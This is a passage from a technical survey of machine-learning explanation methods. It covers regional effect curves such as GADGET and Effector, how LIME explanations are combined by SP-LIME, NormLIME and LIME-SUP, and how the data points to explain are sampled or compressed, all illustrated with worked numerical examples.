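Herbinger and colleagues tested the effect of correlation by repeating the noisy switch experiment with x₁ and x₃ increasingly correlated. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET chose x₃ for the first split in all 30 runs with PD, ALE and SHAP. At 0.9, with a neural network, it chose x₃ in every run with ALE and in 97 per cent with SHAP, but in only 70 per cent with PD. In the other PD runs it split on x₁. With an additive model that included the correct interaction, GADGET chose x₃ in 97 per cent of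 PD runs, so most of the drop with PD came from the network's extrapolation.

ALE is the better basis for splitting in such cases, but it can produce too many regions. In the simulation with the chain of conditions, where five regions were correct, ALE produced a median of seven with boosted trees and nine with a forest, while PD produced five with both. With ALE, PINT also missed a weak interaction that it found with PD and SHAP, possibly because the ALE results depend on the width of the intervals.

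### What the regions reveal in real data

One GADGET application concerns COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained their own model to predict whether COMPAS gave each of 3,373 defendants a high or low score. The average curves show slightly higher predicted risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants.

GADGET split the data by age, at about 32, and then by the number of prior crimes, removing 86 per cent of the spread. The difference between the ethnic groups was small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger ones with many. It was larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few, and an auditor who looked only at the average would underestimate it for these last two groups. The result describes the imitation model, though, and can't show how the commercial system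 works.

In a forest that predicts bike rentals, PINT flagged only the hour and the working-day indicator. A single split on working days removed 88 per cent of their combined ALE spread. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET divided the working days by temperature, and the spread for the hour fell by a further 15 per cent, but the spread for temperature hardly changed. So a feature can be useful for splitting even if its own curve seems to need no split, and a test like PINT may leave it out.

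### What Effector automates

The Effector package computes the average curves, searches for regions, selects which splits to keep and writes a report, all in one call. It supports PD, ALE, RHALE, SHAP dependence and a slope-based version of PD. The search for regions reuses the stored local effects, so it needs no further model calls.

The report gives each feature's heterogeneity in the same units as its importance. In the bike-rental network, the hour has a heterogeneity of 96 rentals, not far below its importance of 122. Splitting first by whether it is a working day, then by temperature on days off and by year on working days, lowers the heterogeneity to 55 rentals.

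Effector also measures how well the curves, added together, reproduce the model's predictions. One average curve per feature explains 70.3 per cent of the variance in the bike model's predictions. The splits for the hour add 18.7 percentage points and those for temperature another 1.1, for a total of 90.2 per cent after rounding. These percentages measure agreement with the model, not how well it predicts real rentals.

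The same score prevents Effector from counting an interaction twice. Splitting the curve for working days by hour and year would add 5.5 points on its own, but it adds nothing once the curve for hour is split, because both sets of splits describe the same interaction. Effector therefore rejects the split for working days. The score is a better criterion than the drop in spread alone, which would favour splitting both features.

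Gkolemis and colleagues suggest starting with the features that are both important and heterogeneous, then looking at less important ones. In the switch model, this order would put the most misleading curves last, because x₁ has an importance of 0 despite a heterogeneity of about 0.58. The explained variance would be a clearer warning, since it rises from 0 per cent with the average curves to 100 per cent after a split on s.

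### Regions for feature importance

*Regional Explanations* proposes a middle level between local and global importance. Its method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all features and another for each feature, with that feature left out. For every data point, it measures how much the prediction error increases when each feature is missing. It then clusters points with similar increases and gives each point its cluster's average increase for each feature. The method needs only a fixed table of inputs and predictions, with no further queries to the model being explained.

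In one test, the model is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is negative and x₃ + x₄ when it is positive. *Regional Explanations* checks whether the two highest-ranked features at each point, excluding x₆, are the two that the model adds there. R-LOCO identified 97 per cent of these features, LIME 53 per cent, SHAP 41 per cent and a single global ranking 50 per cent. SHAP does badly because it averages over unknown values of x₆ and so includes the formula that applies when x₆ has the opposite sign. On a more complex model with products of features, R-LOCO's share fell to 67 per cent, but it reached 94 per cent when the clusters came from the true regions, so the main difficulty was finding the regions.

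However, R-LOCO can't separate the two halves of the switch model. *Regional Explanations* gives almost the same function as a failure case. Squared losses are the same for slopes of +1 and −1, so both halves have identical lists. Adding the signed change in the prediction to each list lets R-LOCO separate them.

The heterogeneity index in *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) can't detect a change of direction either. It measures how much importance would have to move between features to turn one region's profile into another's. If two features have shares of 80 and 20 per cent in one region and 20 and 80 in the other, the index is 0.6. In the switch model, x₁ has all the importance in both halves, so the index is 0. Such measures can show where a model relies on different features, but finding opposite effects requires curves or signed values.

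Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, call such a group of data points a cohort. They point out that simply averaging local explanations within a cohort is a problem because SHAP and LIME may query the model outside it. The average can then change even when the model changes only outside the cohort. CohEx recalculates the explanations using only data from each cohort, forms new cohorts from the results, and repeats both steps.

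Meng and colleagues tested this on bike rentals by randomly altering the model outside each cohort. CohEx's explanations changed by 0.50 on a squared-error scale, compared with 2.53 for a version of REPID adapted to SHAP values. But CohEx's cohorts were much less reproducible, scoring 44 per cent against REPID's 100 per cent, which means identical groupings in repeated runs. REPID's fixed rules may matter more for an audit that others have to repeat.

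### More curves from fewer data points

Enough splitting can always reduce the spread. In the four-point example with the product model, the centred ICE curves for x₁ have a total spread of 25. A split at x₂ = 2.5 lowers it by 80 per cent, to 5. Splitting both halves again lowers it to 0, but each region then contains a single point, so the four regional curves are just the four ICE curves. Smooth interactions like this one need many more splits than a switch, which needs only one.

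A tree of depth 3 can have up to 8 regions, and a tree of depth 6 can have up to 64. With 1,000 data points, 64 equal regions would have about 16 points each, which is very few for an ALE curve with several intervals. GADGET's simulations required at least 40 points per region, which limits the noise but also leaves some interactions unresolved.

The number of curves also grows quickly when many features share the same regions. On a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues discarded features with little spread, then applied PINT, which left 12 features. GADGET found five regions and removed 67 per cent of the spread. The reader has 12 plots instead of 57, but each plot has five curves, which makes 60 in total.

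Giving each feature its own regions avoids unnecessary splits. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses this approach to build a prediction model from regional curves. In its bike-rental model, the hour has separate curves for working days and days off, while humidity keeps a single curve. A shared tree would have split humidity as well. Across 24 datasets, these models had only about eight more curves than a model with one curve per feature. In a 25-person study, participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps of feature pairs.

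## How are LIME explanations combined into a picture of the whole model?

A text classifier can have tens of thousands of features, one for each word, so there would be too many effect curves to read. Each curve also wouldn't show much, because a word is either present or absent. LIME instead gives each word in a document a weight. Several methods then combine the weights from many documents into a ranking of words or a short list of examples.

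### Explaining one prediction

LIME describes each input in terms that people can understand, such as which words it contains, even if the model itself uses something less readable. To explain the prediction for one document, the algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues goes through five steps:

1. Create copies of the document with randomly chosen words deleted.
2. Query the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a closeness weight that falls with its distance from the original.
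4. Select at most K words with the lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression on those K words. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Let $z_j$ be 1 if the copy z contains word j and 0 otherwise. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where D is the distance between the copy and the original x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the closeness weight falls.

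Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "not good" a probability of 0.80 of being negative, and each deleted word halves the closeness weight.

| Copy | Model's prediction | Closeness weight | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| "good" | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The fit starts at 0.20 and adds 0.50 for "not" and 0.05 for "good". The two words interact in the model, where adding "good" raises the probability of a negative review by 0.20 if "not" is present and lowers it by 0.25 if "not" is absent. LIME has only one weight for "good", so it averages these two effects and gives more influence to the copies near the original. If all four copies counted equally, the weight would be −0.025. The kernel width can therefore determine whether "good" appears as evidence for or against a negative review.

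LIME's linear fit is often good enough to predict how a model's output changes when words are removed. A blog post from April 2016, *LIME*, describes a random forest that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 92.4 per cent accuracy. The forest gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. Two of the words in that post, "Host" and "NNTP", had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, although they come from the email header and have nothing to do with religion. Deleting both lowered the probability to about 0.31, as expected from their weights.

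Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a large neural network's prediction for one image took about ten minutes. At those speeds, 1,000 explanations would take less than an hour for the forest but almost a week for the network.

### Choosing which explanations to show

SP-LIME, short for submodular pick, starts from the explanation matrix W. It has one row per document and one column per word, and each entry is the absolute value of a LIME weight. The importance of word j is

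$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to read. SP-LIME then looks for the set V of at most B documents with the highest coverage, which is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of the chosen explanations:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\big]\;I_j.$$

A document whose words are already covered adds nothing, which prevents the list from filling up with near-duplicates. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible for large collections, so SP-LIME uses a greedy rule and keeps adding the document that increases coverage most. Here is an example with three product reviews and a budget of two:

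| Review | "late" | "price" | "screen" | "battery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Review 3 has the highest coverage on its own, 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the greedy rule picks it. Review 2 then adds 0.5 for "battery", which brings the total to 2.0. Reviews 1 and 2 together would have covered all four words and scored 2.4.

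The greedy rule has a guaranteed minimum score because coverage has diminishing returns, meaning a document never adds more to a set than it would to part of that set. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to the best possible score. After B steps, the score is at least $1-(1-1/B)^B$ of the best, which is 75 per cent for a budget of two and never less than $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent.

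This guarantee applies only to coverage, though. A word counts as covered if its weight in a chosen explanation is above zero, however small. The matrix also drops the signs of the weights, so if a word has a positive weight in some reviews and a negative one in others, the reader may see only one of these effects.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that helped in training but were useless on new data. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5 percentage points apart. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest that relied less on such features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with explanations selected by SP-LIME than with randomly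 selected ones, especially when shown only a few explanations.

The test with people used two classifiers for posts about Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on posts from which many of the words that don't generalise, such as header words, had been removed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on 1,638 new web pages |
|---|---|---|
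| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In one experiment, anyone who judged by test accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong classifier. Crowd workers without machine-learning expertise, 100 in each condition, instead saw six documents with up to six highlighted words each. *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides by Singh, reports that 89 per cent correctly chose the cleaned classifier with SP-LIME. People who saw randomly picked LIME explanations did worse.

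In another test, crowd workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words after each round. Three rounds took under 11 minutes of work in total and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages. With SP-LIME, accuracy improved more than with random picks, and workers removed more words, 200 on average compared with 157.

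These results show that well-chosen explanations can reveal a serious flaw, but SP-LIME was well suited to finding this one, because its importance score favours frequent words and the header word "Posting" appears in about 22 per cent of the training posts.

### Why common words come out on top

Suppose one word has a weight of 0.1 in nine documents and another has a weight of 0.8 in a single document. SP-LIME gives the common word an importance of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and the rare one √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Words like "the" and "and" can therefore reach the top of SP-LIME's ranking even if they barely affect any prediction. Averaging over the documents in which each word occurs reverses the order, giving 0.1 for the common word and 0.8 for the rare one.

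Van der Linden and colleagues compared SP-LIME's importance with two alternatives. Average importance divides by the number of explanations in which the word has a non-zero weight:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}}.$$

Homogeneity-weighted importance reduces the score of words whose influence is spread over many classes. It computes SP-LIME's importance separately for the documents in each predicted class c and converts the results into shares $p_{cj}$ that sum to 1. The entropy $H_j$ measures how evenly the shares are spread:

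$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj},\qquad I^{H}_j=\Big(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\Big)\,I_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. With two classes, a word whose influence is all in one class keeps its full score, and an evenly split word drops to zero. A word with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 keeps 28 per cent, if the other words span the whole range of entropies.

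They tested the rankings on two text tasks:

- Sentiment: 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews, with a recurrent neural network that was 85 per cent accurate.
- Topics: about 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes, with a convolutional network that was about 75 per cent accurate.

For each document, they deleted words in order of global importance and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. If $x^{(k)}$ is the document after k deletions, the score is the average over all documents of

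$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big].$$

Suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after one deletion and to 0.4 after two. The score for K = 2 is (0 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3. If deleting the same two words in the opposite order lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.4, the score is only 0.2. A ranking therefore scores higher when it puts the most influential words first.

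Deleting words in order of SP-LIME's importance scored only slightly higher than deleting them in random order. The first few deletions had no more effect than random ones on either task. This would be expected if the ranking begins with common words, since almost every document contains some of them. Both alternatives did clearly better. Average importance was slightly ahead on sentiment, and homogeneity-weighted importance was ahead on topics.

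Both alternatives can mislead. Average importance can rank a word at the top because of one unusual explanation. Homogeneity weighting would give a low score to "not" in a sentiment model if the word strongly affects both positive and negative reviews. The test also has a weakness, because documents with up to 50 deleted words are unlike anything in the training data. Still, it tests the importance ranking directly, which the user studies of SP-LIME did not. The results are a good reason not to treat SP-LIME's importance scores as a global ranking, although the documents it selects may still be useful.

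### NormLIME

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, also average over the explanations that use a feature, but multiply each absolute weight by its share of the explanation. If $E_j$ is the set of explanations that use feature j, its score is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i\in E_j}|w_{ij}|\cdot\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}.$$

A weight of 0.3 contributes 0.15 if the weights in its explanation add up to 0.6, but only 0.03 if they add up to 3. This favours features that dominate their explanations. It only partly solves the problem that weights from different explanations may not be comparable, because multiplying every weight in an explanation by ten still multiplies each contribution by ten.

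NormLIME can also give separate scores for each class by averaging only over inputs that the model assigns to that class. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) argues that researchers have neglected such class explanations. It says that local explanations are anecdotal and that global ones can be too abstract.

Ahern and colleagues tested class explanations on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy. In 83 valid surveys, participants chose which of four images best captured the characteristics of a digit. NormLIME received 939 of the 1,660 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient-based methods 151 and 132. But participants could not know how the network works, so the votes measure which images looked most like the digit rather than which were most faithful to the model.

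A second experiment removed the lowest-ranked features and retrained the network. Removing the half of the pixels that NormLIME ranked lowest did not reduce accuracy, but LIME and SHAP did better when 60 per cent or more were removed. When the experiment removed features from inside the network instead of pixels, NormLIME did better throughout. With 90 per cent of these features removed, its error rose by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for LIME and at least 1.25 for the others. Because it retrains the network, this test measures how useful the features are for the task rather than how much the original network relied on them.

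The LIME baseline also differs from the 2016 method. Ahern and colleagues describe SP-LIME's importance as the square root of the summed squares of the weights, whereas the original sums absolute values. For the two example words above, their version gives 0.3 to the common word and 0.8 to the rare one, which reverses the original ranking. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how NormLIME compares with the original SP-LIME score.

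### One simple model per region

An analyst can also divide the data into a few regions and fit one linear model to the black box's predictions in each, instead of combining hundreds of local models. K-LIME, from the software company H2O, forms the regions by clustering data points with similar feature values. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) object in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* that this clustering ignores the model, and that neighbouring points belong in the same region only if the model behaves similarly at both.

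LIME-SUP finds the regions with a decision tree, in one of two ways:

- LIME-SUP-R fits a linear model to the predictions in a region, then tries possible splits and keeps the one after which two separate linear models fit best. It stops when a linear model is good enough or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
- LIME-SUP-D splits on the slopes of the model instead, so that each region contains points with similar slopes. It multiplies each slope by the feature's standard deviation to make features with different units comparable.

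Hu and colleagues first compared the methods on 50,000 simulated points with six independent features. The log-odds of the outcome were

$$-1+0.5x_1+1.5\max(x_2-1,0)-0.5x_3^2+0.5x_4(x_5+x_6).$$

LIME-SUP-R explained a fitted boosted-tree model with eight regions. It split first on x₃, near zero, then on x₄ and finally on x₂, but never on x₁, whose effect is a straight line. The split on x₃ separates the rising half of a parabola from the falling half, although x₃ doesn't interact with any other feature. REPID and GADGET search only for interactions, so they would have no basis for splitting there. LIME-SUP regions show where a linear description fails, whether because of an interaction or a curved effect.

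The table shows the share of the variance in the black box's predictions that the regional models explained on test data. Hu and colleagues tried three versions of K-LIME, and the last column gives the best result for each dataset.

| Data | LIME-SUP-R | LIME-SUP-D | Best K-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 83.1% | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Personal loans and credit lines (about 37,000 records) | 75.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% |
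| Home loans (1 million records) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

A single linear model explained only 27 per cent in the simulation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated features form no natural clusters, which put K-LIME at a disadvantage. The loan data provide a fairer test, on which LIME-SUP did much better than K-LIME in one case and slightly better in the other. Hu and colleagues used their own version of K-LIME, with the number of clusters fixed to match the tree. A tree also has the practical advantage of defining its regions with simple rules such as "x₃ below 0".

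Unlike LIME, K-LIME and LIME-SUP fit linear models to predictions for real data instead of perturbing individual data points, so they mostly avoid the problem of unrealistic inputs.

### Can LIME weights be turned into an effect curve?

ALE and DALE accumulate slopes, and a LIME weight can look like a slope. Suppose LIME perturbs numerical features by small, symmetric random amounts and runs the regression on the values themselves. The linear fit is then close to the tangent plane of the model, and each weight is close to a derivative:

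$$w_{ij}\approx\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

Averaging LIME's signed weights within intervals and accumulating the averages, as DALE does with gradients, should give a curve that resembles an ALE curve. This inference follows from the definitions of the methods, and the people who invented them do not report it as a result.

For the model x₁ × x₂ and the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), the LIME weights for x₁ would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. Accumulating them gives 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 8.5, the same values as ALE and DALE. SP-LIME's importance score reduces the same weights to a single number, √10 ≈ 3.16.

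*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the standard version of LIME for tables, which instead divides each feature into bins, by default four with equal numbers of training points. For each perturbed copy, LIME draws a random bin for every feature and then a random value within that bin. The regression's inputs record only whether each value is in the same bin as the original.

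LIME's weights compare the model's average prediction in one bin with its average in the others. Suppose the average prediction is 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the four bins of a feature, and all copies have equal closeness weights. A data point in the lowest bin gets a weight of 10 − 30 = −20, because the other bins average 30. Points in the next three bins get about −6.7, +6.7 and +20, so the weights change sign even though the prediction rises steadily.

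In general, with p bins, an average prediction $m_b$ in the point's own bin and an average $\bar m$ over all bins, the weight is

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\,\big(m_b-\bar m\big).$$

Plotting these weights against the feature gives a coarse, centred partial dependence curve, stretched vertically by a third when there are four bins. The weights are already heights on this curve, so it would be a mistake to accumulate them as if they were slopes. This result is also a derivation, and it is exact only if all copies count equally.

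Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, the weights are on average proportional to the model's slopes. But the proportionality factor depends on the bin and the kernel width, and some settings make an important feature disappear from the explanation. In the example above, three bins with averages of 10, 25 and 40 would give every point in the middle bin a weight of zero. In a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they find that LIME correctly ignores features the model doesn't use, but can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into blocks, as trees do.

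The link to slopes also varies for other kinds of data:

- Text: for a linear model, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's value in the document, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). It is closer to a contribution than to a slope.
- Images: adding up the derivatives for all pixels in a patch often comes close to the patch's LIME weight, but *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) warns that this can fail for complicated models.
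- Attention models, which weight the words of a text by their relevance: *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds that LIME and gradient explanations share their main term but otherwise differ considerably.

Anyone turning LIME weights into a curve should check which version of LIME produced them. For numerical features, computing ALE directly is simpler.

### Errors that carry over into the total

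LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same prediction can give different weights. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on this error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

Combining many explanations reduces the noise only if the weights keep their signs. Suppose a feature has no effect, but its weights vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 explanations, the signed average will typically be within about 0.002 of zero, but the average absolute weight will be about 0.04 regardless of the number of explanations. SP-LIME would give this feature an importance of √(1,000 × 0.04) = 6.3, higher than the 5.0 it would give a feature with a real weight of 0.5 in 50 explanations. The lasso step helps by setting many small weights to zero, but it may select different features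 from one run to the next.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the explanations share. Standard LIME draws each feature independently, so when features are correlated it queries the model on unrealistic combinations, much as PD does. The closeness weights give limited protection against this because, in the default version for tables, they depend only on how many features have left their original bin. If the original is a one-room apartment of 25 square metres, a copy with five rooms can get the same weight as a copy with two.

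*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address instability. DLIME, for example, replaces random copies with neighbouring points from the training data, and S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs. Other variants create more realistic copies, for instance by sampling from a model of the data distribution or replacing words with similar ones. G-LIME combines explanations from the whole training set into a global explanation, then uses it as a starting assumption to stabilise each local one.

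It is hard to say which variant is best, because many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the methods. An analyst can at least repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and check whether the global ranking changes.

### Merging patterns in time series

Each column of the explanation matrix must mean the same thing in every row. This is easy for words but not for time series, where a similar peak can occur at slightly different times in two recordings. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by merging similar patterns before combining the explanations.

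Their local method describes each series in terms of four kinds of event: rising stretches, falling stretches, peaks and troughs. It perturbs segments of the series, groups similar events into clusters and fits a weighted linear model that gives each cluster an importance score. L2GTX then builds the global explanation:

1. Merge clusters of the same kind from different series if they are close enough. A rise that starts at step 20 and lasts 10 steps might merge with one that starts at step 23 and lasts 9.
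2. Build a matrix with one row per series and one column per merged cluster, adding up the scores of the clusters that went into each column.
3. Compute SP-LIME's importance for each column and greedily pick series that cover the most important ones.
4. Summarise the events in each covered cluster by the mean and standard deviation of their timing and size.

The result for a class might be a peak at a typical time and height, with a range for each. In a dataset of coffee spectra, where position along the spectrum replaces time, two different networks relied on positions 210 to 240. High peaks mattered most for Robusta beans, while the explanation for Arabica also included lower peaks and troughs.

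Mekonnen and colleagues tested four levels of merging on six datasets. Their faithfulness score ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83 depending on the dataset and network, and it barely changed as the number of clusters fell. The score is the average fit of the local linear models for the selected series. L2GTX fits those models before merging, so merging can change the score only by changing which series the method selects. The stable scores therefore don't show that the merged summary is still faithful to the network. They also don't show whether SP-LIME's importance measure, which did little better than random order on text, ranks merged patterns any better.

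## Which data points should be explained, and how many?

L2GTX explains only 15 or 30 time series per class, even when the dataset contains thousands. This saves time, but the choice of time series affects the result, because a global explanation depends on the data as well as the model.

Suppose a model's predicted price, in thousands, rises by 5 per square metre for central apartments and by 2 for suburban ones. The average absolute attribution of surface is 50 in the centre and 20 in the suburbs, while that of having a lift is 30 in both places.

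| Explained set | PD slope of surface | Importance of surface | Importance of lift | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% central, 80% suburban | 2.6 | 26 | 30 | Lift |
| 50% central, 50% suburban | 3.5 | 35 | 30 | Surface |

Surface ranks first whenever more than a third of the explained apartments are central. The two rankings describe different housing markets, so the analyst has to decide which population the question is about before choosing a sample. A bank's repayment records, for example, cover only the applicants it approved, so a curve computed from them doesn't describe how a credit model treats everyone who applies.

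SHAP values also depend on the background data, which supply values for unknown features. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background distribution as part of the definition of a SHAP value. Comparing an applicant with all other applicants answers a different question from comparing the same applicant only with approved ones, so more computing time won't make the results agree.

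### All the data or a random sample

Using every point in the chosen population removes the sampling error but can be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to compute SHAP values for 9,000 credit records with 100 background points. For PD on tree models, the fast exact algorithms make using all the data practical.

The usual shortcut is to explain only a random sample of the data points. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as does the bound on LIME's random error. Baniecki and colleagues' rough guide is 100 points for a relative error of 10 per cent and 10,000 for 1 per cent.

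The number of points needed depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. If attributions don't vary within each area, a random sample of 25 apartments from the mostly suburban market above would wrongly rank surface above the lift about 5 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the lift's importance were 27 instead of 30, the gap to surface would shrink from 4 to 1, and an equally reliable ranking would need about 16 times as many points.

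Covering small groups takes even more points. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the data, about 13 per cent of random samples of 100 points won't include any of its members.

Software often makes this choice without the user noticing. According to a description of the SHAP package that Baniecki and colleagues cite, some of its tools use 100 random background points when the dataset is larger than that. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) points out that the usual SHAP ranking also has no measure of uncertainty or stability. As with LIME, repeating the calculation shows whether the ranking is stable.

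### Samples balanced by class

Mekonnen and colleagues draw the same number of time series from each class. In a dataset of 4,921 engine noise recordings with two classes, this gives 60 to explain. A balanced sample suits their method, which describes each class separately, because a rare class gets as many examples as a common one.

If the goal is a single average for the whole population, balancing changes the answer. In the apartment example, a sample with equal numbers from both areas gives surface an importance of 35, although the correct value for the mostly suburban market is 26. Weighting each area by its true share corrects this:

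$$0.8\times 20+0.2\times 50=26.$$

When one group is small, a balanced sample with weights is often better than a random one. It gives reliable figures for the small group, and the weights still recover the overall average if the analyst knows how large each group is.

### Guided-LIME: choosing points by the structure of the data

SP-LIME picks a few explanations to show, but it first needs a LIME explanation for every candidate data point. *Guided-LIME* (Sangroya, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of candidates with formal concept analysis, a method for finding groups of objects that share attributes.

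The method starts from a table of yes-or-no attributes. Here is one with four apartments:

| Apartment | Large | Many rooms | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | No |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. Apartments A and B form one concept, with the attributes "large" and "many rooms". Apartment B alone forms a more specific concept, with all three attributes. Ordering the concepts from general to specific gives a lattice. The analyst can use it to find rules such as "large apartments have many rooms".

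Guided-LIME turns every numerical feature into a yes-or-no attribute, builds the lattice and keeps the rules that hold for the largest share of the data. It then checks which data points follow each rule and selects points that cover many rules without repeating each other. SP-LIME chooses its examples from this smaller set.

Sangroya and colleagues tested this with random forests on data about iris flowers, heart disease and income. They added random noise features and counted how often one of them ranked first or second in an explanation. Over 100 runs, this happened less often with Guided-LIME than with SP-LIME on randomly selected points.

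Their second test compared calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should have about the same calibration error as the model. Guided-LIME's error was closer to the model's than random SP-LIME's was in 11 of 12 comparisons, but some margins were tiny. For heart disease without noise features, the average calibration error was 0.125 for the model, 0.165 for Guided-LIME and 0.169 for random SP-LIME. Explaining all points gave 0.136, closer to the model than either method. The test is also indirect, since two classifiers can have the same calibration error and disagree on many cases.

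Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) make a more direct comparison in *Equi-explanation Maps*. They selected four explained points and used the explanation of the nearest one to predict the model's output at each of 500 other points. The table shows how often these predictions matched the model's output, averaged over four types of classifier.

| Data | SP-LIME | Guided-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 49% | 62% |
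| Diabetes | 56% | 62% |

Selecting the points by structure helped, but neither set of four explanations described the model well, since random guessing would match a yes-or-no classifier half the time. Chowdhury and colleagues drew the 500 points uniformly from the range of the features, so some points may be unlike any real patient.

Another option is to explain many points and then choose which explanations to keep. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, treat each local explanation as a small prediction model. They keep a few that together predict the black box's output within a fixed tolerance for as many data points as possible. For many problems, five local models were enough to imitate the black box faithfully. The reader has fewer explanations to study, but the method still has to compute all of them first.

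### Compressing the data

Guided-LIME selects points that cover many rules, so common cases may not appear in the sample as often as they do in the data. Distribution compression instead selects a small set of points with nearly the same distribution as the full data. Baniecki and colleagues propose to "compress then explain", using the small set wherever a method would otherwise use a random sample.

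They measure the difference between the data and the sample by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, k(x, y), which is a similarity score between two points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and sample points $s_1,\dots,s_m$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,s_j).$$

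The first two terms are the average similarity within the data and within the sample. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the two distributions are identical, the result is zero.

In the four-point example with the model x₁ × x₂, the PD slope of x₁ is the mean of x₂, whose values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the effect of keeping only two of the points, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 applied to x₂.

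| Values of x₂ kept | MMD | PD slope (2.5 with all four points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.23 | 3 |

The pairs with the lowest MMD spread over the data most evenly, but they don't give the most accurate slope here. MMD measures the worst-case difference in averages over a class of smooth functions, and the mean of x₂ is only one such average. If the analyst instead wanted the share of points with x₂ equal to 2 or 3, the correct answer would be 0.5. The pair 1 and 3 would give this answer, while the pair 1 and 4 would give 0. A low MMD is therefore a sensible goal when the analyst wants many curves or doesn't know the shape of the model in advance.

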